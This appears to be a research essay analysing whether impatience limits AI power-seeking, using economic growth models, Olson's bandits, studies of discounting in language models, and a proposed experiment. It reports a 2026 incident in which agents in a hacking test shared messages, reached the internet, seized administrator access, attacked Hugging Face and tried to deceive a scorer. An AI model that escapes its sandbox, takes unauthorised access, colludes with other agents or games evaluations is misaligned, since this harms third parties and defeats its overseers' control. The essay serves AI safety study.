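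Foresight can also keep an agent away from what O'Donoghue and Rabin call a "temptation trap", a period with a large immediate reward and an even larger delayed loss. Suppose that acting in week 3 brings 20 but leads to a punishment of 24 later, while the other weeks are as before. In week 3, an agent with β = 1/2 values acting at 20 − 12 = 8, which is more than the 6.5 from waiting. A naive agent therefore acts in week 3 and ends up with −4. A sophisticated agent predicts this and takes the 3 in week 1, so it acts sooner but on a smaller scale.

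### Whether premature grabs are less dangerous

A system that acts too soon has fewer resources and less access than it would have had later. People are more likely to notice while they can still stop it, and one failed attempt might lead them to check other systems. Carlsmith observes that if several systems go rogue separately, more time between attempts gives people a better chance to correct one problem before the next begins.

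But a premature grab can still be large enough. If lasting control required a position worth 7 in the film example, the sophisticated agent would act too soon to get it, while the naive agent would succeed with 8. The naive agent's impatience would keep it from getting 13, but wouldn't protect anyone else.

The danger also depends on how vulnerable people are at the time. Carlsmith distinguishes situations where a system could successfully go rogue without seriously threatening human control from those where a failure of safeguards might be irreversible. Early power grabs are most useful as warnings in the first kind of situation. In the second, acting before the ideal moment may lower the system's chance of success without making the attempt safe.

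Impatient systems may also make more attempts, because they give little weight to what happens if they fail. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63%. In practice, people would probably respond after the first few failures, which would lower that chance. But if developers replaced every system they caught grabbing power early, without fixing the cause, they might gradually be left with patient systems.

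## Whether small gains add up to control

Even if every step benefits an agent, it gains control only if it keeps enough of what it gains. An AI system that obtains extra computing capacity on Monday and trades it away on Tuesday may benefit from both steps, but it is no closer to control. The stepwise argument therefore works only if an impatient agent keeps its gains and builds on them, and impatience gives it reasons not to do either.

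### Some power and catastrophic power

Most people pursue some power. Thorstad, for example, wants his monthly salary, and money is a form of power. But far fewer people pursue great power at serious expense to others, and very few seek total and permanent control over humanity. He doesn't think this is only because they expect to fail, since most people find the idea of ruling the world rather unappealing.

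The modest claim, which he calls Goal Pursuit, is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue some of the same things. Fears of a takeover depend on a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that agents will pursue these things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Evidence for the modest claim doesn't establish the stronger one.

The theorems about keeping options open leave the same gap. Thorstad imagines "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If the network is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that agents will tend to enter it. An agent could therefore have a huge number of options without controlling anyone.

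An agent can end up with catastrophic power without wanting it, which partly answers the stepwise argument. A shopkeeper who opens another branch whenever the last one makes a profit may eventually have a monopoly she never planned. If she dislikes monopolies, she might stop when she sees one coming. But an agent that gives no weight to distant outcomes won't try to avoid them. It would stop only if it disliked something about the next step, such as immediate harm to people.

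How much power an agent seeks also depends on how hard that power is to get. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, observes that most people have little reason to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. People have roughly the same abilities as their peers, and laws and social pressure make many kinds of power hard to get. Their modest ambitions are therefore weak evidence of how much power an agent would seek if it could get much more with much less effort.

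### Keeping power after using it

In a footnote to the same report, Carlsmith suggests that far-sighted agents are more likely to want to keep power for a very long time, while myopic agents are more likely to "give up" a type of power once they are "done with it". If he is right, an impatient agent might gain power repeatedly without ever having much of it at once.

Whether small gains add up to control depends on what it takes to keep the power. Suppose a system has a permission that it will next need in 20 periods, when it will be worth 5. Until then, keeping the permission active takes effort worth 0.1 per period. With a discount factor of δ = 0.99 per period, the future use is worth about 4.1 today and the upkeep about 1.8, so the system keeps the permission. With δ = 0.9, the use is worth about 0.6 and the upkeep about 0.9, so the system lets it lapse. A system with δ = 1 and a present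 bias of β = 1/2 would keep it, because it values the use at 2.5 and the upkeep at about 1.05.

If the upkeep were free, even a system with δ = 0.1 would have no reason to give the permission up. Impatient systems therefore tend to keep power unless it lapses by default. To use impatience as a safeguard, people could make permissions expire unless the system reapplies. This wouldn't help if the system could do enough damage before they expired.

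### How far an impatient agent accumulates

Economists have studied a similar problem with saving. In the standard growth model, which builds on Frank Ramsey's 1928 work, people use capital such as machines to produce output. They consume some of the output and turn the rest into more capital. Capital wears out, and each extra unit adds less output than the one before.

Suppose k units of capital produce k^0.3 units of output a year, and 5% of the capital wears out annually. One more unit of capital then adds 0.3 × k^(−0.7) to yearly output. Let ρ be the agent's impatience rate, the yearly rate at which it discounts the future, so that its yearly discount factor is e^(−ρ). The agent keeps adding capital as long as the extra output exceeds the sum of its impatience rate and the depreciation rate. It stops when the two are equal:

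0.3 × k^(−0.7) = ρ + 0.05

At k = 2, for example, another unit of capital adds about 0.18 a year. An agent with ρ = 0.02 needs 0.07, so it keeps investing. An agent with ρ = 0.20 needs 0.25, so it lets some of its capital wear out. The table shows the level of capital at which different agents settle.

| Impatience rate ρ | Yearly discount factor | Capital settles near | Yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|
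| 0.02 | 0.98 | 8.0 | 1.87 |
| 0.20 | 0.82 | 1.3 | 1.08 |
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| 2.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.41 |

In this model, impatience limits how much capital an agent accumulates but doesn't stop it from accumulating some. Raising the impatience rate from 0.02 to 0.20 cuts the agent's capital to about a sixth. Even the most impatient agent in the table keeps some capital, because the first units are so productive that any agent that gives the future some weight will invest in them.

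The limit also applies to agents that start above it. If someone gave 8 units of capital to the agent with ρ = 0.20, it would consume more than it replaced until about 1.3 units were left. This resembles Carlsmith's myopic agent giving up power, except that the growth model's agent keeps a little capital.

### How present bias affects saving

Inconsistent discounting matters less here than steep discounting. In *Ramsey Meets Laibson in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, Barro (1999) studies sophisticated households that discount the near future more steeply than the distant future and can't bind themselves to a plan. He assumes logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction.

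Such a household consumes a constant fraction of its wealth, including future wages. An exponential discounter does the same, so the household saves exactly like an exponential discounter with a different impatience rate. The equivalent rate is an average of the household's short-term and long-term rates. For β-δ discounting with a very short present, it is about ρ/β. With ρ = 0.02 and β = 1/2, it is 0.04, which would lower the capital in the example from 8.0 to about 5.6.

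Barro also tries a smoother discount function, in which the household's impatience rate is 0.52 a year for the immediate future but falls towards 0.02 within a few years. This household saves like an exponential discounter with a rate of 0.052, which corresponds to capital of about 4.7 in the example. A household that looks extremely impatient about the immediate future can therefore build up more than half as much capital as a patient one.

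The equivalence also means that nobody can tell from a household's saving alone whether its discounting is inconsistent. If the equivalence carries over to AI systems, a system that accumulates resources steadily might still have inconsistent preferences.

The ability to make binding plans reduces accumulation at first but increases it in the long run. In one of Barro's simulations, households that suddenly become able to commit to all their future consumption raise their current consumption by 76% and leave the saving to their later selves. For about five years, they have less capital than households without this ability. After that they have more, and they end up with 96% more. If their extra short-term impatience is a fifth as large, they end up with only 10% more. An AI system that learned to bind its later selves might likewise seem less acquisitive for a while.

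### Where power may differ from capital

The growth model assumes that an agent has to give something up to gain capital, but access and influence may come without any saving. Suppose a system gains 0.1 units of access a year as a by-product of its ordinary work, because people gradually trust it with more. If 5% of its access lapses each year, the total settles at 2 units. If 1% lapses, it settles at 10, and if none lapses, it grows forever. These results don't depend on the impatience rate.

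Durability alone would help an impatient agent much less than not having to make a sacrifice. If capital never wore out but the agent still had to save for it, the agent with ρ = 0.02 would settle at about 48 units instead of 8.0, while the agent with ρ = 0.20 would settle at 1.8 instead of 1.3.

The more easily an impatient system can trade its influence for an immediate reward, the more likely it is to do so instead of keeping that influence. The system in the earlier example did this when it gave up its operators' trust for immediate access.

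Another assumption is that returns diminish. Suppose instead that every unit of capital earned 0.30 a year after depreciation, however many the agent had. With logarithmic utility, the agent's capital would grow at a rate of 0.30 − ρ, so an agent with ρ below 0.30 would never stop accumulating. After 20 years, the agent with ρ = 0.20 would have about seven times its starting capital, and the agent with ρ = 0.02 about 270 times. The agent with ρ = 0.69 would run its capital down.

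Returns might even increase with scale. Suppose the next unit adds 0.1 × k to yearly output, where k is the number of units an agent already has. With 5% depreciation, an agent with ρ = 0.20 that judges each unit by its current return would start investing once it had 2.5 units. One with ρ = 0.02 would need only 0.7. After that, neither would have a reason to stop. Impatience would determine how large a head start the agent needed, and developers might provide one by giving a new system broad access from the start.

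In practice, the value of each further gain in power probably follows no single pattern. A second copy of a password is worth almost nothing to someone who already has the first. On a committee of three, one seat isn't enough to decide a vote, two seats decide every vote, and a third adds little. An impatient agent might never give anything up to get the first seat, even though it would do so for the second if it already had the first.

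The growth model also assumes that the price of capital never changes. But gains can make the next step easier, as when access to one computer helps an agent break into others. If this halved the price of capital, the agent with ρ = 0.20 would settle at about 3.5 units instead of 1.3, and a second halving would raise that to about 9.4. Each halving multiplies the agent's capital by about 2.7. So if the price halved every time its capital grew by that factor, the agent would never settle.

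These replies show how an impatient agent could accumulate a lot, but control also depends on what everyone else has. If the earlier impatient agent (ρ = 0.20) and patient agent (ρ = 0.02) both earn a constant 0.30, the impatient agent's capital keeps growing, but the patient agent's capital grows about sixfold relative to it every ten years. To keep up, the impatient agent would have to earn 0.48. A system much more capable than its rivals might manage this, but one only slightly better would fall behind and might never get close enough to near-absolute power for Tarsney's firmer predictions to apply.

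### Bandits who stay and bandits who move on

Human rulers offer a rough test of these ideas. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, compares roving bandits, who plunder a place and leave, with stationary bandits, who stay and keep taking from the same people. Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s, was known for using his army to suppress roving bandits. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though warlords taxed heavily and pocketed much of the money.

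In Olson's explanation, nobody has much reason to produce anything if roving bandits are likely to take it all, so there is soon little left to steal. A stationary bandit gets more in the long run by taking only part of what people produce and protecting them from other thieves. He may even pay for public goods if they increase the income he can tax.

This restraint requires patience. An autocrat who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it. He also gains by printing money and refusing to pay his debts. At the limit, Olson writes, he has the incentives of a roving bandit and becomes one.

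Suppose a ruler can either seize a farm, which is worth 100 to him, or leave it alone and collect 10 a year in taxes, starting now. If his yearly discount factor is δ, the taxes are worth 10/(1 − δ) to him, so he leaves the farm alone only if δ is above 0.9. This supports the view that impatient agents use up the sources of their power.

But a ruler can impoverish a country without losing control of it. Olson argues that an autocrat's subjects may not overthrow him even if they would be better off without him, because each person who resists takes on the full risk of doing so and gets only a tiny share of the benefit. He notes that resolute autocrats have survived while imposing terrible suffering on their people. Plunder might therefore limit an impatient ruler's wealth much more than his hold on power.

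Some rulers also consume in ways that give them more power. Olson thinks autocrats harm society mostly through their appetite for military power, international prestige and larger territories. In the growth model, an agent that consumes more today has less capital tomorrow, but a ruler who enjoys conquest may end up with a larger army and more land. The same could be true of an AI system that valued resources for their own sake.

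Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that much of Olson's argument treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and gives Stalin and Mao as exceptions. If the objection is right, a ruler can hold power securely for decades without investing in his country as Olson's theory predicts.

Olson's explanation of democracy shows another way gains can fail to add up to control. He thinks democracy is most likely to emerge when no leader or group can overpower all the others and the groups can't divide the territory into small autocracies. In England, the groups that had defeated the Stuart kings by 1689 had each gained power, but none was strong enough to impose its will on the rest. They agreed to share power through Parliament and to protect themselves with an independent judiciary and a Bill of Rights.

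He also points out that democratic leaders may have even shorter time horizons than typical autocrats. People in secure democracies still sign very long contracts, because courts and laws outlast the leaders. An organisation can preserve something even if the individuals in charge are short-sighted. A company might do the same for an AI system that lacks the patience to save for itself, by keeping its accounts active, storing its data and giving its successor the same access.

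### Elected leaders who expand their power

The closest human parallel to a stepwise power grab may be what the political scientist Nancy Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement. In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), she describes elected leaders who weaken the checks on their power one at a time, often through legal channels, instead of seizing control in a coup. Turkey and Ecuador are among her examples.

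Such steps can pay off quickly. A leader who puts allies on a court may win the next case there, and one who gains influence over broadcasters may get better coverage the same week. Each step can also make the next one easier, since a friendly court is less likely to block a new law. We would expect this pattern if the stepwise argument is right.

A patient leader planning to rule for 20 years would take the same immediately useful steps as one who only wanted to win the next vote. The two would differ when a step hurt them now but helped much later, such as giving up a popular policy to win over generals whose support would matter in ten years. If successful leaders made many such sacrifices, patience was probably important. If they rarely did, the stepwise argument would be more convincing.

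The successful cases may also be a biased sample. Impatient leaders who move too early might lose an election or a court case before anyone thinks of them as potential autocrats. Patient leaders would then be overrepresented among those who gained lasting control. So cases where people gained power gradually don't show that patience was unnecessary.

### Whether having power makes people more patient

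An agent might also become more patient as it gains power. Joshi and Fast (2013), in *Power and Reduced Temporal Discounting*, tested this on people in three experiments. In the first, they told online participants that they would be either the manager or a worker in a four-person team. The manager would choose the workers' tasks. Before starting, participants chose repeatedly between $120 immediately and various amounts in a year.

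According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Powerful People Are Looking Out For Their Future Selves*, workers on average wanted at least $88 extra to wait, while managers wanted $52. Joshi and Fast express this as a discount rate, the extra amount divided by the immediate amount.

In the other two experiments, students wrote about either a time when they had power over someone or a trip to the grocery store. The third experiment also included a group who wrote about lacking power, and it used days of cleaner air instead of money.

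| Experiment | Participants recruited | Discount rate with power | Discount rate in comparison groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team roles | 73 | 0.43 | 0.73 (workers) |
| Memories, money | 59 | 0.40 | 0.55 (grocery store) |
| Memories, air quality | 85 | 0.40 | 0.57 (lacking power), 0.52 (grocery store) |

Among 96 employed people in a fourth study, those who felt more powerful at work had larger lifetime savings, even after Joshi and Fast controlled for income, age, sex and social status. This is a correlation, and people who are already patient may be more likely both to save and to get powerful jobs.

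The experiments are better evidence about cause and effect, but they are small. If power had no effect, differences at least as large as theirs would arise by chance about 2% to 4% of the time. Their participants also only remembered having had power or expected to assign a few word puzzles, so they may not react like someone who runs a country.

In the title of their 2018 commentary on the paper, *Does Power Reduce Temporal Discounting?*, Zhang and Smith question whether the effect exists. But in *Do the powerful discount the future less?*, Duan, Wu and Sun report that power reduced discounting in an experiment, in a repeat of that experiment, and in a survey of employees. The effect is plausible, but too uncertain to be strong evidence in an argument about AI.

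If power really did make people more patient, and the same were true of an AI system, the discounting barrier would be weaker. Suppose power reduced an agent's impatience rate in the same proportion as in the team experiment, from 0.20 to about 0.12. In the growth model, its capital would then settle at about 2.3 instead of 1.3. The extra capital might give it more power, which might make it more patient again. But Joshi and Fast think power makes people more patient by making them feel more connected to their future selves, and an AI system might have no such feeling.

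Olson's theory suggests that a ruler who may soon lose power has good reason to take what he can now, even if he cares a lot about the future. Suppose an AI system has an impatience rate of 0.02 but also faces a 0.20 yearly rate of being shut down and losing everything. It discounts the future at a combined rate of 0.22, so its capital settles at about 1.2. If the danger disappeared, its capital would settle at 8.0 with no change in its preferences. People who had seen only its earlier saving might have concluded that the system was too impatient to accumulate much power.

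## What current AI systems show

An agent's saving is a poor guide to how it discounts the future, but researchers can put choices directly to language models, the systems behind chatbots and most current AI agents. Several studies have offered models a choice between money now and more money later. Reports from 2026 describe AI agents that took access nobody had given them while they were working on a task. None of these sources covers both how an agent discounts and how it behaves during a task.

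### Money now or money later

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and another sum, from $500 to $30,000, after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the sum that would make a model equally likely to choose either option. If that sum was $2,000 for a delay of two years, for example, the model's discount function at two years was 1,000/2,000 = 0.5. They then checked whether an exponential or a hyperbolic formula better fitted the curve formed by these values.

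For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the hyperbolic formula fitted closely and the exponential one poorly. Across the other models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale and the exponential fit worsened. This trend covers only models whose answers produced a consistent curve, because Mazeika and colleagues left out the rest.

The shape of the curve alone isn't enough to show that larger models give considerable weight to the future, as they conclude. A hyperbolic discounter with a large κ may discount most of a reward's value over a delay of a month or less.

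Their questions also didn't directly test whether a model reverses its preference, because one option was always immediate. To test that, researchers would have to offer the same two payments further in the future as well.

### Studies that disagree

Two studies reached opposite results on whether language models are more patient than people. *LLM economicus?* (2024) used sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, and found that every model it tested discounted future money more steeply than people do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reported discount rates three to eight times lower than human ones, with κ, the discount rate, below 0.005 for the models and about 0.013 for people. If these are daily rates, as is usual for the questionnaire used, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 now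 to people and at least $87 to the models. Newer models may be more patient, but the two studies also asked different questions, so it's hard to tell.

Small changes in procedure also affect how patient a model is. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues had models reason step by step before answering, a model with 4 billion parameters showed more present bias, while one with 8 billion became more patient.

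Some models may have no discount function to measure. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later (about $25, $55 or $85). A model that discounts consistently should wait more often when the extra money is greater and less often when the delay is longer. Most of the models didn't follow this pattern, including several that reason before answering.

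Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a more basic failure when they added a deadline. They gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 or more in ten years. In the key cases, the money was needed within one to five years, so only the $20,000 would arrive in time. The small model they studied most closely chose the ten-year option about half the time. Its choice depended mostly on the order of the options, and raising the later sum to $500,000 made almost no difference.

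Leading models did much better. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude models chose the useful option 95% to 100% of the time, although the smaller Claude models seemed to rely on a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines. Failing to plan around a deadline is therefore mainly a weakness of less capable models, so it would be unwise to rely on it as a safeguard.

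The same researchers also changed the small model's time preference by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, which multiplied its odds of choosing a long-term option by about 3.4. A developer who measured a model's impatience would have to measure it again after any further training.

### Why these answers may not predict actions

When a model chooses between money now and money later, it neither receives the money nor waits for it, and its choice may only repeat what it has read about people. In an exchange reproduced in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chose the earlier payment until it fell to 16 cents, then chose 20 cents paid three weeks later. Asked why, it cited the common human pattern of hyperbolic discounting. Its answers might show that it knows the textbook result, not that it discounts this way itself.

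The model's choices may also be financial advice. *EconEvals* (2025) has the model choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum later, and calculates the interest rate that best explains its choices. A model that chooses to wait a year only for $105 or more may be treating 5% as a fair return on the user's money. This is weak evidence of whether it would take extra access now or keep its operators' trust for later.

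The timescales also differ, since the questions concern weeks, months and years, while an agent's task may consist of thousands of actions over a few hours. A model's training could lead it to ignore everything after its current task, even if it recommends that users save for retirement.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' stated preferences carry over to open-ended answers. They asked questions such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and compared the answers with the model's earlier rankings. The largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence of consistency, but the models were still only answering questions, not acting on their preferences.

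Even if we took the recent estimates at face value, they would give little support to the idea that discounting is a barrier to a power grab. With κ = 0.004 per day, a model would make a sacrifice today for a prize three years away if the prize were more than about 5.4 times as large as the sacrifice. A model that patient might well accept some periods in which it loses more than it gains.

### Access taken during tests

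In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, each AI agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a shared board they had improvised, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

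OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their reasoning and actions.

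The behaviour began during training. On May 8, an agent without internet access had to fill in a spreadsheet using files from the internet. It tried to get around the restriction and failed. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note asking if other agents could supply it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and by May 26 some had reached the internet, partly by using information they had shared.

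| What the agents gained | How soon it was useful | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| May: a message board, then internet access | Within the same training runs, to look for missing files | Agents kept exchanging messages, which OpenAI erased on July 6 |
| June 26: administrator access to an internal store of software packages | From the same day, to run commands and share results | OpenAI revoked it on July 5 |
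| July 9: control of a computer that an outside customer was renting | The same morning, for online research | Agents later used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face |
| July 10–13: accounts, data and servers at Hugging Face | Within hours, to look for information about the test | Agents extended it until Hugging Face locked them out |
| July 13: administrator access to the package store again | METR isn't sure whether agents used it | On July 19, agents running a different model used material left behind to regain it |

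In most of these cases, the agents could use what they gained the same day. They also used it to gain more. OpenAI reports that in under 13 hours they went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to holding administrator-level access across several parts. This supports the claim that access can be worth taking for its use within hours or days, even to an agent that gives no thought to what it might bring in ten years.

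But "useful" here means only that the access let the agents do more. METR found that they often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to come across something interesting. They never found a general way to get past the scoring system, at least during the period METR studied. The incident shows that the agents acted as though access might soon help them, but it doesn't show that access improved their results.

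The gains also did not amount to lasting control. Most of the agents active on the board stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because something outside shut them down. OpenAI and Hugging Face took back most of the access within days. The return of administrator access on July 19 is more worrying, because agents that had played no part in the original break-in inherited its results. To stop small gains from adding up, defenders would have to remove what the agents left behind as well as stop the agents.

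METR notes that other companies' agents have improvised similar message boards in other incidents. It also cites a UK AI Security Institute report on unsanctioned behaviour during the institute's own cyber tests.

### What the agents wanted

Early press coverage assumed that the agents were trying to steal answers. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. It also quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

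METR's later investigation found that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored. According to Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), within four hours they had a cheat that worked for every task and let them work out the flag without using the assigned weakness. But they believed a scoring system would read their records and disqualify them for getting the flag this way, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so they could have submitted the flag immediately and received a perfect score.

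METR had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
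| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. If they are roughly right, the 66 agents with a general interest in infrastructure and credentials come closest to seeking power as a resource for many purposes. But 97 of the 100 agents wanted information about scoring, so at least 63 of those 66 did too, which means they had a use for the access in their current task.

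One of the most active coordinators seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after other agents found no connection between the company's systems and the test. This fits Carlsmith's suggestion that short-sighted agents give up power once they have no use for it. However, the agent's record ends soon afterwards, so it may have used up its computing budget.

Agents also rejected some steps. One asked the others whether it should email a researcher to request access to a private dataset, but dropped the idea after another objected that this would be manipulative. METR found that such concerns rarely limited what agents did. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, so models' statements about what they consider acceptable may predict their actions no better than their statements about money do.

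### What the incident reveals about patience

The agents' persistence is hard to reconcile with steep discounting at every action. An agent with γ = 0.99 per action gives a score 1,000 actions away a weight of about 0.00004, so almost any small reward along the way would distract it. Yet many agents worked for days towards a score they would receive only at the end. They may have treated the whole run as the present, or persisted out of habit without weighing the score at all.

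Some agents near the end of their budgets even took risks to try to send the other agents information about the scoring process, knowing that it would arrive only after they had stopped. An agent that cared only about its own run would gain nothing from this.

A volunteer might also lose nothing. Many of the volunteers had already seen the flag and expected to fail, and other agents used this to persuade them. One with a large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Its payoff from the step was therefore about zero, so even a slight wish to help could be enough for it to volunteer. Another agent, which still hoped to pass, estimated that a similar experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%, and it called the experiment off.

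The agent that started the main board also gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and that agent went on to direct hundreds of others. The project could continue without any single agent pursuing it throughout. The discounting barrier concerns one agent and its later selves, so it may protect less against many short-lived agents that can leave each other notes.

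### Other explanations

The agents may simply have been trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the programs. In a comment on an investigator's post about the incident, first published on Planned Obsolescence, a reader suggested that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator could all become useful to a system that is trying very hard to complete its task.

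OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. This fits the reader's explanation, since an agent can pursue a passing score while ignoring the task's rules. If that is what happened, the incident supports the stepwise argument's claim that access is useful for many goals, but it is weak evidence about whether the agents would seek control when their tasks didn't call for it.

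Training could also have turned these actions into habits. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents. The earlier message board and internet access were available during part of that training. If agents that used them scored better, training would have reinforced looking for such resources, and the model might keep looking for them even when doing so brought no benefit.

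METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. METR has called for investigations that do. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. An agent acting from habit might not be weighing future rewards at all, in which case its patience or impatience wouldn't explain what it did.

### An experiment that varies the delay

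Researchers could test these explanations by changing when access earns points but not how many it earns in total. Suppose an agent earns points for working through a series of simulated tasks, each 60 steps long. At the start of one task, it finds an account it has no permission to use. Opening the account takes time in which the agent would have earned 1 point, and the account later brings in 3 points.

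Depending on the run, the 3 points arrive immediately, after 10, 50 or 100 steps, or never. After 100 steps, the agent is working on the next task. The agent knows this in advance. An exponential discounter opens the account if 3 × δ^k is greater than 1, where k is the delay in steps. The table shows which agents would open it.

| Agent | Immediately | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | Never pays |
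|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.5 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Exponential, δ = 0.99 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cares only about the current task's score | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Takes access out of habit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some agents would give the same answers for different reasons. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.98 would open the account at a delay of 50 steps but not 100, and so would an agent that cares only about the current task. A 120-step task would tell them apart, because the 100-step payoff would arrive before the task ended. The task-focused agent would then open the account, while the discounter would still refuse.

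An agent that valued access for its own sake would look like one that sought it out of habit. To tell them apart, researchers could offer the agent a kind of access unlike any in its training, which should weaken a habit more than a goal.

Present bias needs a different test, because an agent with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 values the delayed 3 points at 1.5, which exceeds the 1-point cost of opening the account, so it would open the account at every delay. Suppose instead that the account brought in only 1.5 points, and researchers asked the agent ten steps beforehand what it would do. It would plan to open the account, since it would value the cost at 0.5 and the benefit at 0.75. When the time came, it would value the cost at 1 and the benefit still at 0.75, so it would not open the account.

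The experiment has to rule out reasons for refusing other than impatience. A 1% chance per step of losing the account before the payoff would have the same effect as a discount factor of δ = 0.99, so the payoff must be certain and the agent must believe that it is. Researchers should also offer a permitted action with the same cost, delay and reward. An agent that took the permitted action but left the account alone would be showing restraint rather than impatience.

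With 200 runs per delay, the share of agents that opened the account would have a standard error of at most about 3.5 percentage points, so a fall from 80% to 50% would be easy to see. The agents might behave differently if they realised they were being tested, although the July agents knew they were being tested and took the access anyway.

A second stage could examine whether agents keep what they gain. Once the account had paid out, researchers could let the agent keep it open at a small cost, or use it to open a larger account that would pay out only after several more tasks. If the agent let the first account lapse, that would show only that it takes access when it has an immediate use for it. It would be much stronger evidence of accumulation if the agent kept paying for access it didn't yet need and used that access to get more.
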